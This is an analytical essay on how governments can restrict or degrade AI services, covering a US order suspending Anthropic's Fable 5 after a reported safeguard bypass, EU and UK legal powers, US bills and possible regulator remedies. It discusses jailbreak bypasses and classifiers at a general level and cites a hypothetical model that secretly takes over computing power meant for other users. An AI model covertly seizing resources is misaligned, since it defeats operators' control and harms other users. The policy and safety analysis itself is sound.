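Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments, which would review a licence application, had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. S&P Global's report of the hearing (2026) mentions no technical findings in his testimony.

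Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested several less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, and the government could easily have repeated the tests.

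If Anthropic's results are right, the order gave little protection against this danger, because anyone who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. As written, the order also left American criminals free to use Fable 5. The government can answer that the order was a precaution. In the first days, officials could not know whether someone would extend a narrow bypass into a broad one, and Fable 5 ran on a model that Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the public version offline for 18 days.

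Anthropic's broader objection was that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything new. Reddie agrees that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to misuse, and favours layers of imperfect defences. Anthropic's objection is persuasive against a rule that any bypass justifies a recall, but less so if, as Sacks claimed, the government acted because Anthropic would not fix a bypass it knew about.

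In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power in an essay earlier that month. Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of such a power.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order made little sense, partly because it might drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order undercut the government's own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Some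 European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

### The suspicion of retaliation

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

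Officials did little to counter this suspicion. Two days after the order, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the department had been right to throw Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). The government also left online other models that Anthropic said could do the same things, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) refers to "bad blood" among the people involved.

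But the complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to want the company punished. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order and lifted it within three weeks in return for security measures. As far as the public terms show, the order did not make Anthropic give way in the dispute over military use.

The White House also asked Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, to limit its next model. This weakens the claim that the government was interested only in Anthropic, but OpenAI got a request before its release, while Anthropic got an order three days after its own. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had also received a request first and turned it down, which would explain much of the difference. A real security concern combined with very little patience for Anthropic would fit all the facts, but so would a milder form of retaliation.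 Commerce could have made retaliation seem less plausible by publishing its reasons and applying the same test to other models.

### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new ones.

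The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably safe in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick named three things Anthropic had agreed to and warned that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also announced several measures that do not appear in Sobhan's description of the letter.

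| Measure | Required or offered |
|---|---|
| Looking for security risks and dealing with them | Condition in Lutnick's letter |
| Working with the government on protocols for these and future models | Condition in Lutnick's letter |
| Reporting malicious activity to the government | Condition in Lutnick's letter |
| New classifier | Officials wanted the weakness fixed, and Anthropic built the classifier while working closely with them |
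| Early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards | Offered by Anthropic |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Offered by Anthropic |
| A common scale for rating how serious a bypass is | Offered by Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

The two groups are hard to separate. A company whose best product is offline has good reason to offer measures before anyone demands them, and early testing could easily fall under the duty to cooperate on protocols. Early testing also resembles the voluntary scheme in an executive order of 2 June, under which companies can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

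The three conditions are also hard for an outsider to check. Only the government can decide whether Anthropic is cooperating enough, whereas anyone could see whether a social network had appointed a representative in Turkey. The technical fix was easier to test, and Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, it supports lifting the order but also makes imposing it harder to defend.

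### Falling back to a weaker model

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. This fallback is a form of degraded service. Unlike throttling, it changes the quality of the answer and need not delay it.

Falling back to an older model can be much more precise than closing the newer one. Someone who asks Fable 5 to translate a letter notices no change, and a programmer whose harmless request sets off a false alarm still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. That answer may be just as good if the bug is simple, but with a difficult bug the programmer may lose the ability that made Fable 5 worth paying for.

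Falling back to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model refuses the request or can't help with it as the stronger one could. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results in the Amazon report, so sending it similar requests would do little to reduce that danger. The fallback makes more sense as a safeguard against tasks that Opus 4.8 cannot do.

During the suspension, customers had to make the same switch for all of their work. Software that calls a model may depend on details of that model's output, such as its formatting, and a business may have tested its product with only one model. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check their contracts, data rules and testing requirements before moving work to a substitute. A regulator that orders a fallback should therefore expect some business customers to have an outage, even though the provider still answers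 every request.

### Effects on customers

The harm caused by the suspension is largely unknown. Legion told the court that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion's claim was made in seeking an urgent remedy, and it doesn't show what happened to other customers.

Revenue figures are little help in measuring the order's effect. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so customers had little time to depend on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* also notes that the available revenue estimates were about two and a half months apart, too far to isolate the effect of a 19-day interruption. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do far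 more damage.

The threat of another order may have mattered more to Anthropic than the lost sales. The company was preparing to go public, and FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimate of the chance that this would happen before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the delay to come mainly from having to explain to investors that the government could shut off the company's best product at short notice. FutureSearch made this forecast while the order was in force, and it does not measure what the order cost.

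### The request to OpenAI

The closest later case was a request rather than an order. On 25 June, while both Anthropic models were still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

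OpenAI agreed but said publicly that this was not how it preferred to release models. It opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after making changes during talks with officials, but Altman did not describe the changes (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying companies did not need permission.

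The order against Anthropic probably made the request harder to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the government had tools to limit their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid relies on the same kind of visible threat. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it wanted good relations with the government and a two-week delay did it little harm.

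A request is quicker and less disruptive than an order, but harder to challenge. Legion could ask a court to cancel the export control on Anthropic's models, while a business waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge, and officials could say that OpenAI itself had decided to wait.

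## Legal powers to restrict an AI service

Many of the legal doubts about the Claude order arose because the Commerce Department used an export law to restrict a chatbot. The European Union and the United Kingdom have laws written for restricting AI models or online services, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. The laws differ on who decides, what the authority has to prove, whether a judge takes part and how a restriction ends. Most do not make clear whether the authority can order anything milder than a withdrawal or a block.

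### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, comes closest to a power designed for restricting a model. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the power and exercises it through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, which a recent package of amendments to the Act left unchanged. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

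- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright, a summary of the training data and, for foreign providers, a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm) in the EU;
- restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

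The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't carry out a requested measure. The fine can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

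No judge has to approve the request. The provider normally has at least ten working days to give its views beforehand, and it can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The measure stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it.

The first item of Article 93 oddly omits Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but it needs an evaluation and a substantiated concern before it can request a particular safeguard. The text sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing the model. Read literally, it makes these harsher measures easier to justify than a safeguard. A court would probably correct this by asking why the Commission had not tried a safeguard first.

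The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission may be able to act against a provider's newest model but not yet against an older one still on sale.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, which the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, as the office's "first tool of choice". The office reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. Starting with talks matches the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but the formal steps that follow have no fixed order or waiting times.

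Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue, a more formal round of talks under Article 93. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. For example, a provider whose model is good at finding security holes might offer to serve only customers who have proved their identity. The Commission could then enforce a restriction that the provider helped to write, rather than imposing its own.

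Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction and no condition for lifting it, so a provider would depend on whatever the Commission wrote into its decision.

### Rate limits and new-user freezes under Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act doesn't mention rate limits or new-user freezes, so the Commission would have to treat them as ways to "restrict the making available on the market". The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free.

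A new-user freeze fits this definition well. EU product law has long distinguished a withdrawal, which stops goods from reaching new buyers, from a recall, which takes them back from people who already have them. Like a withdrawal, a freeze stops supply to new customers and leaves existing ones alone. Since Article 93 lists restriction next to withdrawal and recall, a restriction should include measures milder than either.

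A rate limit is harder to classify. Suppose the Commission wanted a provider to cut each customer's allowance from 1,000 requests a minute to ten. The provider could object that the model would still be available to everyone, and that the Commission may decide whether a model is on the market but not how heavily each customer uses it. The Commission could reply that limiting a factory to selling 100 cars a month would restrict the supply of cars, and that a rate limit does the same to a service. EU law also requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves their aim, so it would be strange if the Commission could withdraw a model completely but couldn't order a milder measure. The Commission probably has the better argument, though the EU's courts would make the final decision.

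The purpose of a restriction may matter more than its type. The Commission could readily explain why it needed a rate limit that protects computer systems by slowing automated attacks. A freeze on new users over missing paperwork would be harder to defend because its purpose is to coerce the provider, which would answer that the Commission could fine it instead, without shutting out the public. The Commission would then need evidence that a fine had failed or was likely to fail. It could cite the record of N26, a bank that made costly repairs after a small fine and a cap on new customers.

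The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by requesting a rate limit after an evaluation, as a way to reduce systemic risk, or by accepting one as a binding commitment. However, it could not use Article 93 to have internet providers throttle a chatbot, because the article applies only to model providers. A foreign company that ignores both the request and any fine could therefore keep serving Europeans.

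### Temporary restrictions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines among other services, includes a power that authorities can use without the provider's cooperation. The Act is relevant to Grok, which is built into the social network X, but many standalone chatbots don't clearly fit the Act's categories.

X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would have to ask an Irish court for the restriction. The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, could request the regulator to do this. The conditions are strict:

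1. The authorities have exhausted their other powers, and the breach continues and causes serious harm.
2. The regulator has required the company's management to adopt an action plan, and the company has not done enough.
3. The breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

The regulator must also give interested parties at least two weeks to comment before it goes to court, unless it is acting at the Commission's request.

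The court can restrict access for four weeks. It can let the regulator extend the restriction by further four-week periods, up to a maximum number that the court sets. Before each extension, the regulator has to check that the provider still hasn't taken the necessary steps and that the restriction doesn't unduly cut people off from lawful information. The order should cover only the service involved in the breach, or the provider's whole website or app if a narrower restriction is technically impossible.

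"Restriction of access" might include throttling, but the conditions make throttling an unlikely choice. If a service is contributing to crimes that threaten lives, a judge has little reason to slow it down instead of blocking it.

A model provider has less protection under the AI Act than a platform has under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can ask the provider to withdraw its model from a market of about 450 million people, and it needs neither a judge's approval nor a time limit. This is probably because the AI Act borrows from product safety law, which lets officials take a dangerous appliance off the market without going to court, whereas the Digital Services Act covers platforms that carry other people's speech. That reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot that millions of people use to look up information and write.

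### Britain's two kinds of order

British law lets Ofcom restrict a service through other companies, but only with a court's approval. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service restriction order requires businesses that support or promote a service to stop doing so. The Act's examples include payment firms, search engines, advertising networks and social networks that show the service's content. Under section 146, an access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to the service.

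To get a service restriction order, Ofcom usually has to show that the provider has failed to meet a duty and is still failing to meet it. Ofcom must also show that the provider has ignored steps it ordered, would probably ignore them, or has left a fine unpaid in a case where Ofcom ordered no steps. Alternatively, Ofcom can show that the danger is too serious to wait for the usual procedure. The court applies much the same test of harm and proportionality as for an access restriction order, and must consider the rights of the provider, the businesses that would carry out the order and British users.

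A service restriction order normally comes before an access restriction order because section 146 requires Ofcom to show that a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm. This sequence makes sense for a commercial chatbot because, if payment firms stopped handling its subscriptions, the provider would lose British income while people could still use the free version. It makes less sense for a free tool with no income, where Ofcom could try to persuade the court to go straight to an access restriction.

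Payment orders also show that the British test allows some pressure on providers. A payment firm's withdrawal prevents harm mainly by making the provider more willing to comply or less able to continue, since it doesn't itself remove harmful pictures or change a chatbot's answers. The Act lists payment services as a target, so the court can presumably accept this indirect kind of prevention.

Both orders can apply to part of a service, so a court could restrict a single feature. An access restriction order can also require a company to "withdraw, adapt or manipulate" its service in order to impede access. Slowing a chatbot severely would impede access to it, so a court could probably order an internet provider to throttle it, although Ofcom usually describes the power as one to block. A judge would also want to know how slower answers prevented harm, which Ofcom would struggle to explain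 for a text chatbot.

In urgent cases, Ofcom can seek an interim order under section 145 or 147 before it has established a breach. For an interim access restriction, section 147 (*Interim access restriction orders*) requires initial evidence that a full application would succeed and a risk too serious for Ofcom to wait. The interim order ends on the date the court sets, or earlier if the court grants a full order against the same companies or rejects the application for one.

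Full orders must also have an end date or a fixed period. Unlike the traffic cuts under Turkey's Law 5651, they don't lapse automatically when the provider complies. A provider that complied early would presumably have to go back to court.

### Which AI services British law covers

Ofcom can use these orders only against services that the Online Safety Act regulates. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with one another, works as a search service, or publishes pornographic content. Many standalone chatbots do none of these. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore be covered while one that answers only from its training is not, even if both give the same dangerous advice.

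Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom was able to open its investigation in January 2026 because Grok was part of X. If the company had offered Grok's image tool only as a separate app, Ofcom might have had no power over it.

Parliament has since given ministers a way to close this gap through the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which both became law on 29 April. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicted that the government would use these Acts to extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots through secondary legislation, which is made by ministers under an existing Act. The Crime and Policing Act also makes individuals criminally liable for failing to comply with certain Ofcom decisions on intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's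 *Online Safety*. This liability is another step short of a block, and it puts pressure on managers without making the service worse for users.

Even a wider Online Safety Act would be an imperfect tool for enforcing duties on model providers, because the government's plan concerned illegal content. A company that refused to let outsiders test whether a new model could help build weapons might not breach any duty concerning such content.

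### The suicide forum case

Ofcom came close to using its court powers against a suicide discussion forum run by a US-based provider. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, has linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the United Kingdom. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records that the case began on 9 April 2025, soon after the Act's duties on illegal content took effect.

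On 1 July 2025 the forum introduced a geoblock, which turns away visitors whose internet addresses appear to be British. Its landing page at first promoted ways around the block, but the forum removed that advice after Ofcom objected. In November, the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that British users could still reach the forum through a mirror site, a copy under another domain name. Ofcom later found that registered British users could also log in without a VPN.

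On 13 May 2026, Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and gave it until 28 May to comply with its duties. Ofcom also said it was preparing to seek a court order. The forum then blocked British users from logging in, except for a very small number who still could for technical reasons.

Ofcom (2026) announced on 20 July that it had no further legal routes, because a court order requires a continuing breach and the geoblock now kept out the vast majority of British users who did not use a VPN. It could not demand changes that would affect users worldwide. Ofcom considered a conditional order that would take effect if the forum removed its geoblock, but the Act has no procedure for one. The fine, due on 12 June, was still unpaid.

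The threat of a court order may have worked, since the forum closed the remaining route after Ofcom announced its plans. The fine is a less likely explanation because the provider didn't pay it. But the forum had little to lose by blocking British users itself, since an order would have excluded most of them anyway. By acting first, it also kept the ability to remove the block later, and Ofcom would then have to show a new breach.

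An AI provider could end a British case in the same way, by leaving the country before the court rules. Leaving would be expensive for a company with millions of British subscribers, so the threat of an order might persuade it to comply instead. A small provider with few British customers could leave at almost no cost. Either outcome would protect people in Britain, at least those who don't use a VPN, but only compliance would make the product safer.

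The case took more than 15 months from its opening to Ofcom's announcement. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports that supporters of the Act find its enforcement too timid, while critics say it leads services to remove too much. He argues that when Parliament gives a regulator such broad powers, it must also impose safeguards, which inevitably slow enforcement. This is a fair defence of Ofcom's procedure, but 15 months is a long time compared with the life of an AI model; Anthropic, for example, released, lost and restored Fable 5 in about three weeks.

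### The powers Ofcom wants

Ofcom has asked Parliament to consider making the orders easier to get. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from Ofcom's head of online safety, proposes several changes:

- allowing orders when a breach has ended but the provider could easily resume it, which would cover the suicide forum;
- allowing orders solely because a provider has not paid a fine;
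- allowing an interim order when Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent and serious, since the present test requires almost as much evidence as a full order;
- confirming that one order can be extended to mirror sites without another hearing.

Griffiths also suggests that Ofcom could have its own power to make a provider act temporarily in urgent cases, without going to court first.

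The figures on unpaid fines support his case. By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based abroad, and Griffiths expects larger firms with British assets to be more likely to pay. The figures therefore show that fines often fail against small foreign services, but they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI or Google would pay.

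Restricting a service because of an unpaid fine would be openly coercive. Suppose a foreign chatbot company had fixed its safety problem but still owed £1 million. An order against its payment services would pressure the company to pay, but British users would lose their subscriptions to a product that was now safe. This might be worthwhile, because companies that expect never to pay have little reason to fear a fine. If Parliament agreed, it would have to relax the rule that an order must serve to prevent harm, or decide that deterring other companies counts as preventing harm.

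### The American proposals

The United States has no comparable statute for AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would provide one. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July 2026 version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later substantial modifications. It gave much of the work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that would need a government licence to assess developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an under secretary of commerce would write the rules for these bodies, although the bill created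 that post only in a line among its definitions. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have fewer clear breaches to answer with a partial restriction.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer complied, as the FDA can with a new drug, instead of taking a popular service away from the public.

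A licensing system also suits partial restrictions. An official who can refuse a release might approve it for 100 trusted companies, or for everyone except anonymous users. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice, which has included a limited release of GPT-5.6. Whether the regulator could attach such conditions would depend on the bill's final wording, because American courts don't always accept that a power to refuse includes a power to approve on any terms.

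Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act also contains the clearest power short of a block, but it applies to the development of models instead of access to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. This power is closer to the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth than to any of the restrictions on chatbots. Existing customers would notice nothing, but the company would fall behind its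 rivals, which may be a stronger threat than losing sign-ups for a month. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because capabilities are hard to measure.

Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a separate bill that explicitly covers throttling. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In June, slowing its models for everyone would not have helped Anthropic comply with an order to exclude foreigners.

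None of the three main proposals was law on 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced their outline of AI safety legislation, published on 19 November. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

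The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model. Those powers would take effect almost immediately after enactment, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law in March 2027, the government could stop a model that spring but would have to wait until September 2028 for most of the milder tools in the middle of the enforcement pyramid.

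The table compares the powers already in force with the American proposals.

| Power | Who decides | Main grounds | Court's role | Steps short of a block | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Review afterwards | New-user freeze very likely, rate limit probably | No set end; commitments can close a case |
| EU Digital Services Act | National court, at a regulator's request | Continuing breach, serious harm and a crime threatening life or safety | Approval first | Limited to one service where possible | After four weeks, unless extended |
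| UK service restriction order | Court, at Ofcom's request | Continuing breach and a need to prevent harm | Approval first | Loss of payments, advertising or search results | On the date the court sets |
| UK access restriction order | Court, at Ofcom's request | As above, with significant harm that a service restriction can't prevent | Approval first | App store removal, restriction of one part, probably throttling | On the date the court sets |
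| Three US proposals, not in force | Commerce Department | Danger or, under MONITOR, lack of approval | Normally review afterwards | Limits on development under SAFE AI, possibly conditions on release under MONITOR | Depends on the final text |

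## What a degraded-service remedy for a model provider would look like

The laws that let a regulator restrict an AI service list few measures short of a block, so the regulator would have to design most of a degraded-service remedy itself. It could order a model provider to stop taking new customers, lower its rate limits, serve only verified users, switch off a feature, return to an earlier model or delay the next one. Providers already have the tools for most of these measures because they need them for their own emergencies.

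### A menu written for developers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides an early list of measures for developers who discover a serious danger after releasing a model. The measures fall into five groups: limits on who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do and what they may use it for, and finally shutdown.

They also advised developers to decide in advance what would trigger each measure. In one of their examples, a developer has evidence that someone used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

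Later papers kept these options but gave less guidance on when a developer should use them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the same measures as a spectrum that needs thresholds and continuous monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes escalating measures, from limiting request rates to suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing the whole platform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to pause development "when necessary" without explaining what would make a pause necessary.

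How a restriction should end has received even less attention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained when it could resume. There is also little evidence about which measures work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) classified the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 database entries, but its data cover only which responses the media reported, not whether they reduced harm.

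A regulator can borrow these options, but it needs measures that it can check. A developer that voluntarily restricts its own model presumably wants the restriction to work, while a provider acting under an order may do as little as it can.

### Six measures a regulator could order

An order freezing new users has to define "new user" carefully, because an existing business customer could otherwise add 10,000 employees to its account or use its API key to launch a public app. O'Brien and colleagues list separate caps on end users and on the applications built on a model, and a regulator would probably need both. Inspectors could check compliance by trying to open accounts and by comparing the provider's billing records from before and after the order. The freeze costs a fast-growing company much more than one with a settled customer base. It does little about danger from existing users, though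 it does keep banned users from returning under a new name.

Rate limits reduce dangers that require many requests, but not those that require only one answer. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 requests to search a company's software for weaknesses. At 1,000 requests a minute the search takes 50 minutes, and at ten a minute it takes about three and a half days, which gives the provider time to notice. But an attacker with 100 accounts can still finish in 50 minutes, so a low limit works only if accounts are hard to get.

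Inspectors can test a rate limit by sending requests until the provider refuses them, but they would also need a sample of usage logs to check that the provider hasn't exempted its best customers. An order could cover a single model, as Anthropic's own limits did in July 2026, when many subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on the restored Fable 5. A stricter limit would cost a provider most if its revenue came from heavy users who pay by the token, and less if it was short of computing capacity anyway.

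An order to serve only verified users requires the provider to check who its customers are before they can use a model or feature. This makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a name after an attack. The provider pays for the checks and loses people who don't want to hand over identity documents. Inspectors can try to get in without verification and audit a sample of the provider's files. As with the Claude order, the requirement is hardest to apply to people who use business customers' apps. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its model open to trusted customers but shuts it down completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

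Switching off a feature is usually the most precise measure. A provider could stop its model from browsing the web, running programs or working on long tasks unsupervised, and stop customers from retraining it. An inspector can confirm within minutes that a feature is off. The disruption depends on how many customers need the feature, and even a modest change can break their software. If the provider lowers the limit on how much text the model can handle at once, for example, every request over the new limit fails.

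Removing a capability, such as skill at designing viruses, is much less certain. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A regulator would have to test the model repeatedly, as with Grok's safeguards.

Returning to an earlier model deprives the provider of whatever advantage the new one gave it over competitors, but it removes only the dangers that the new model added, and the older one may share the fault. In another hypothetical case, O'Brien and colleagues describe a model that secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. Its developer withdraws it and refuses to restore any earlier version until it knows whether those versions could do the same. Compliance is also harder to check than it looks, because users see a model's name and its answers but not which model produced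 them. Inspectors could put a fixed set of difficult questions to the model and compare its answers with those recorded from the older one, or they could examine the provider's servers.

Delaying a provider's next release does not disrupt service for current users. It does nothing about the model they already have, but it keeps any further danger from reaching the public. The delay can hurt the provider badly when its competitors are close behind. A public launch is easy to see, but a provider might release the new model as a minor update to the old one. The order should therefore define a new model by something measurable, such as the amount of computing used to train it or a jump in its test results.

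### Matching the measure to the breach

When a provider withholds safety documents, the most suitable remedy is usually to delay its next release. Nobody yet knows whether the current model is dangerous, so restricting millions of users would be hard to justify, and the provider can end the delay in a day by handing the documents over. The strongest objection is that the provider may be withholding them because the current model is dangerous, in which case the delay protects nobody. That is a good reason for the regulator to set a short deadline and test the current model itself in the meantime. A delay also puts no pressure on a company with no launch planned, so a new-user freeze makes more sense there.

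When a safeguard fails, the provider should switch off the feature or capability it was supposed to protect. This stops the danger while the provider works on a repair, and most customers can carry on as before. If the danger can't be separated from the rest of the model, the provider can send risky requests to an older model.

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so the regulator needs a threshold for restricting service. If each failure led to a restriction, companies would stop looking for failures, and researchers who found one might hesitate to report it. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The regulator could act only on high scores, and never when weaker public models would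 give the same help. The regulator would have to do the scoring itself, because a provider has an interest in a low score.

An unreported incident is the hardest breach to match with a service restriction because the harm has already happened. If nobody knows the cause, the regulator could require lower rate limits and user verification for the part of the service involved while outside investigators read the logs. These limits would keep a repeat smaller and easier to trace, which matters because the provider has shown that it can't be trusted to report one. But if the provider has already found and fixed the fault, the restriction punishes users without protecting anyone. A fine and an outside monitor are better in that case, and in my view this objection is strong enough to make them the normal remedy.

 

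A provider that releases a model without the required testing should normally have to return to its last tested model. This puts everyone back where they would have been and removes the head start the provider gained by skipping the tests. The return should happen quickly because customers soon come to depend on a new model. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early systems withdrawn before this could happen: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, after three days.

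The best argument against returning users to the old model is that it may be easier to misuse, since developers often improve safeguards between versions. The regulator should therefore quickly compare the two models' safeguards before ordering a return. If the breach comes to light only after several months, barring new users and setting a testing deadline would probably do less damage than a return.

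### An invented case in three steps

Suppose a provider called Halden releases Halden 4, a model that can run programs and operate other computers. The law requires Halden to give the regulator its test reports, but it hasn't. A researcher then finds a way past the safeguard meant to stop the model from breaking into computers. The regulator's testers try the method 3,000 times on a practice network and get in 90 times. The previous model, Halden 3, can't break in. If the law permits each step, the regulator could proceed as follows.

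| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10 break-ins in 3,000 attempts, and no repair within 10 days | Halden fails a second test by day 30 | The test reports are still missing on day 90 |
| Measure | Halden switches off the program-running feature for unverified users | Everyone except approved security teams returns to Halden 3 | Halden may not release Halden 5 |
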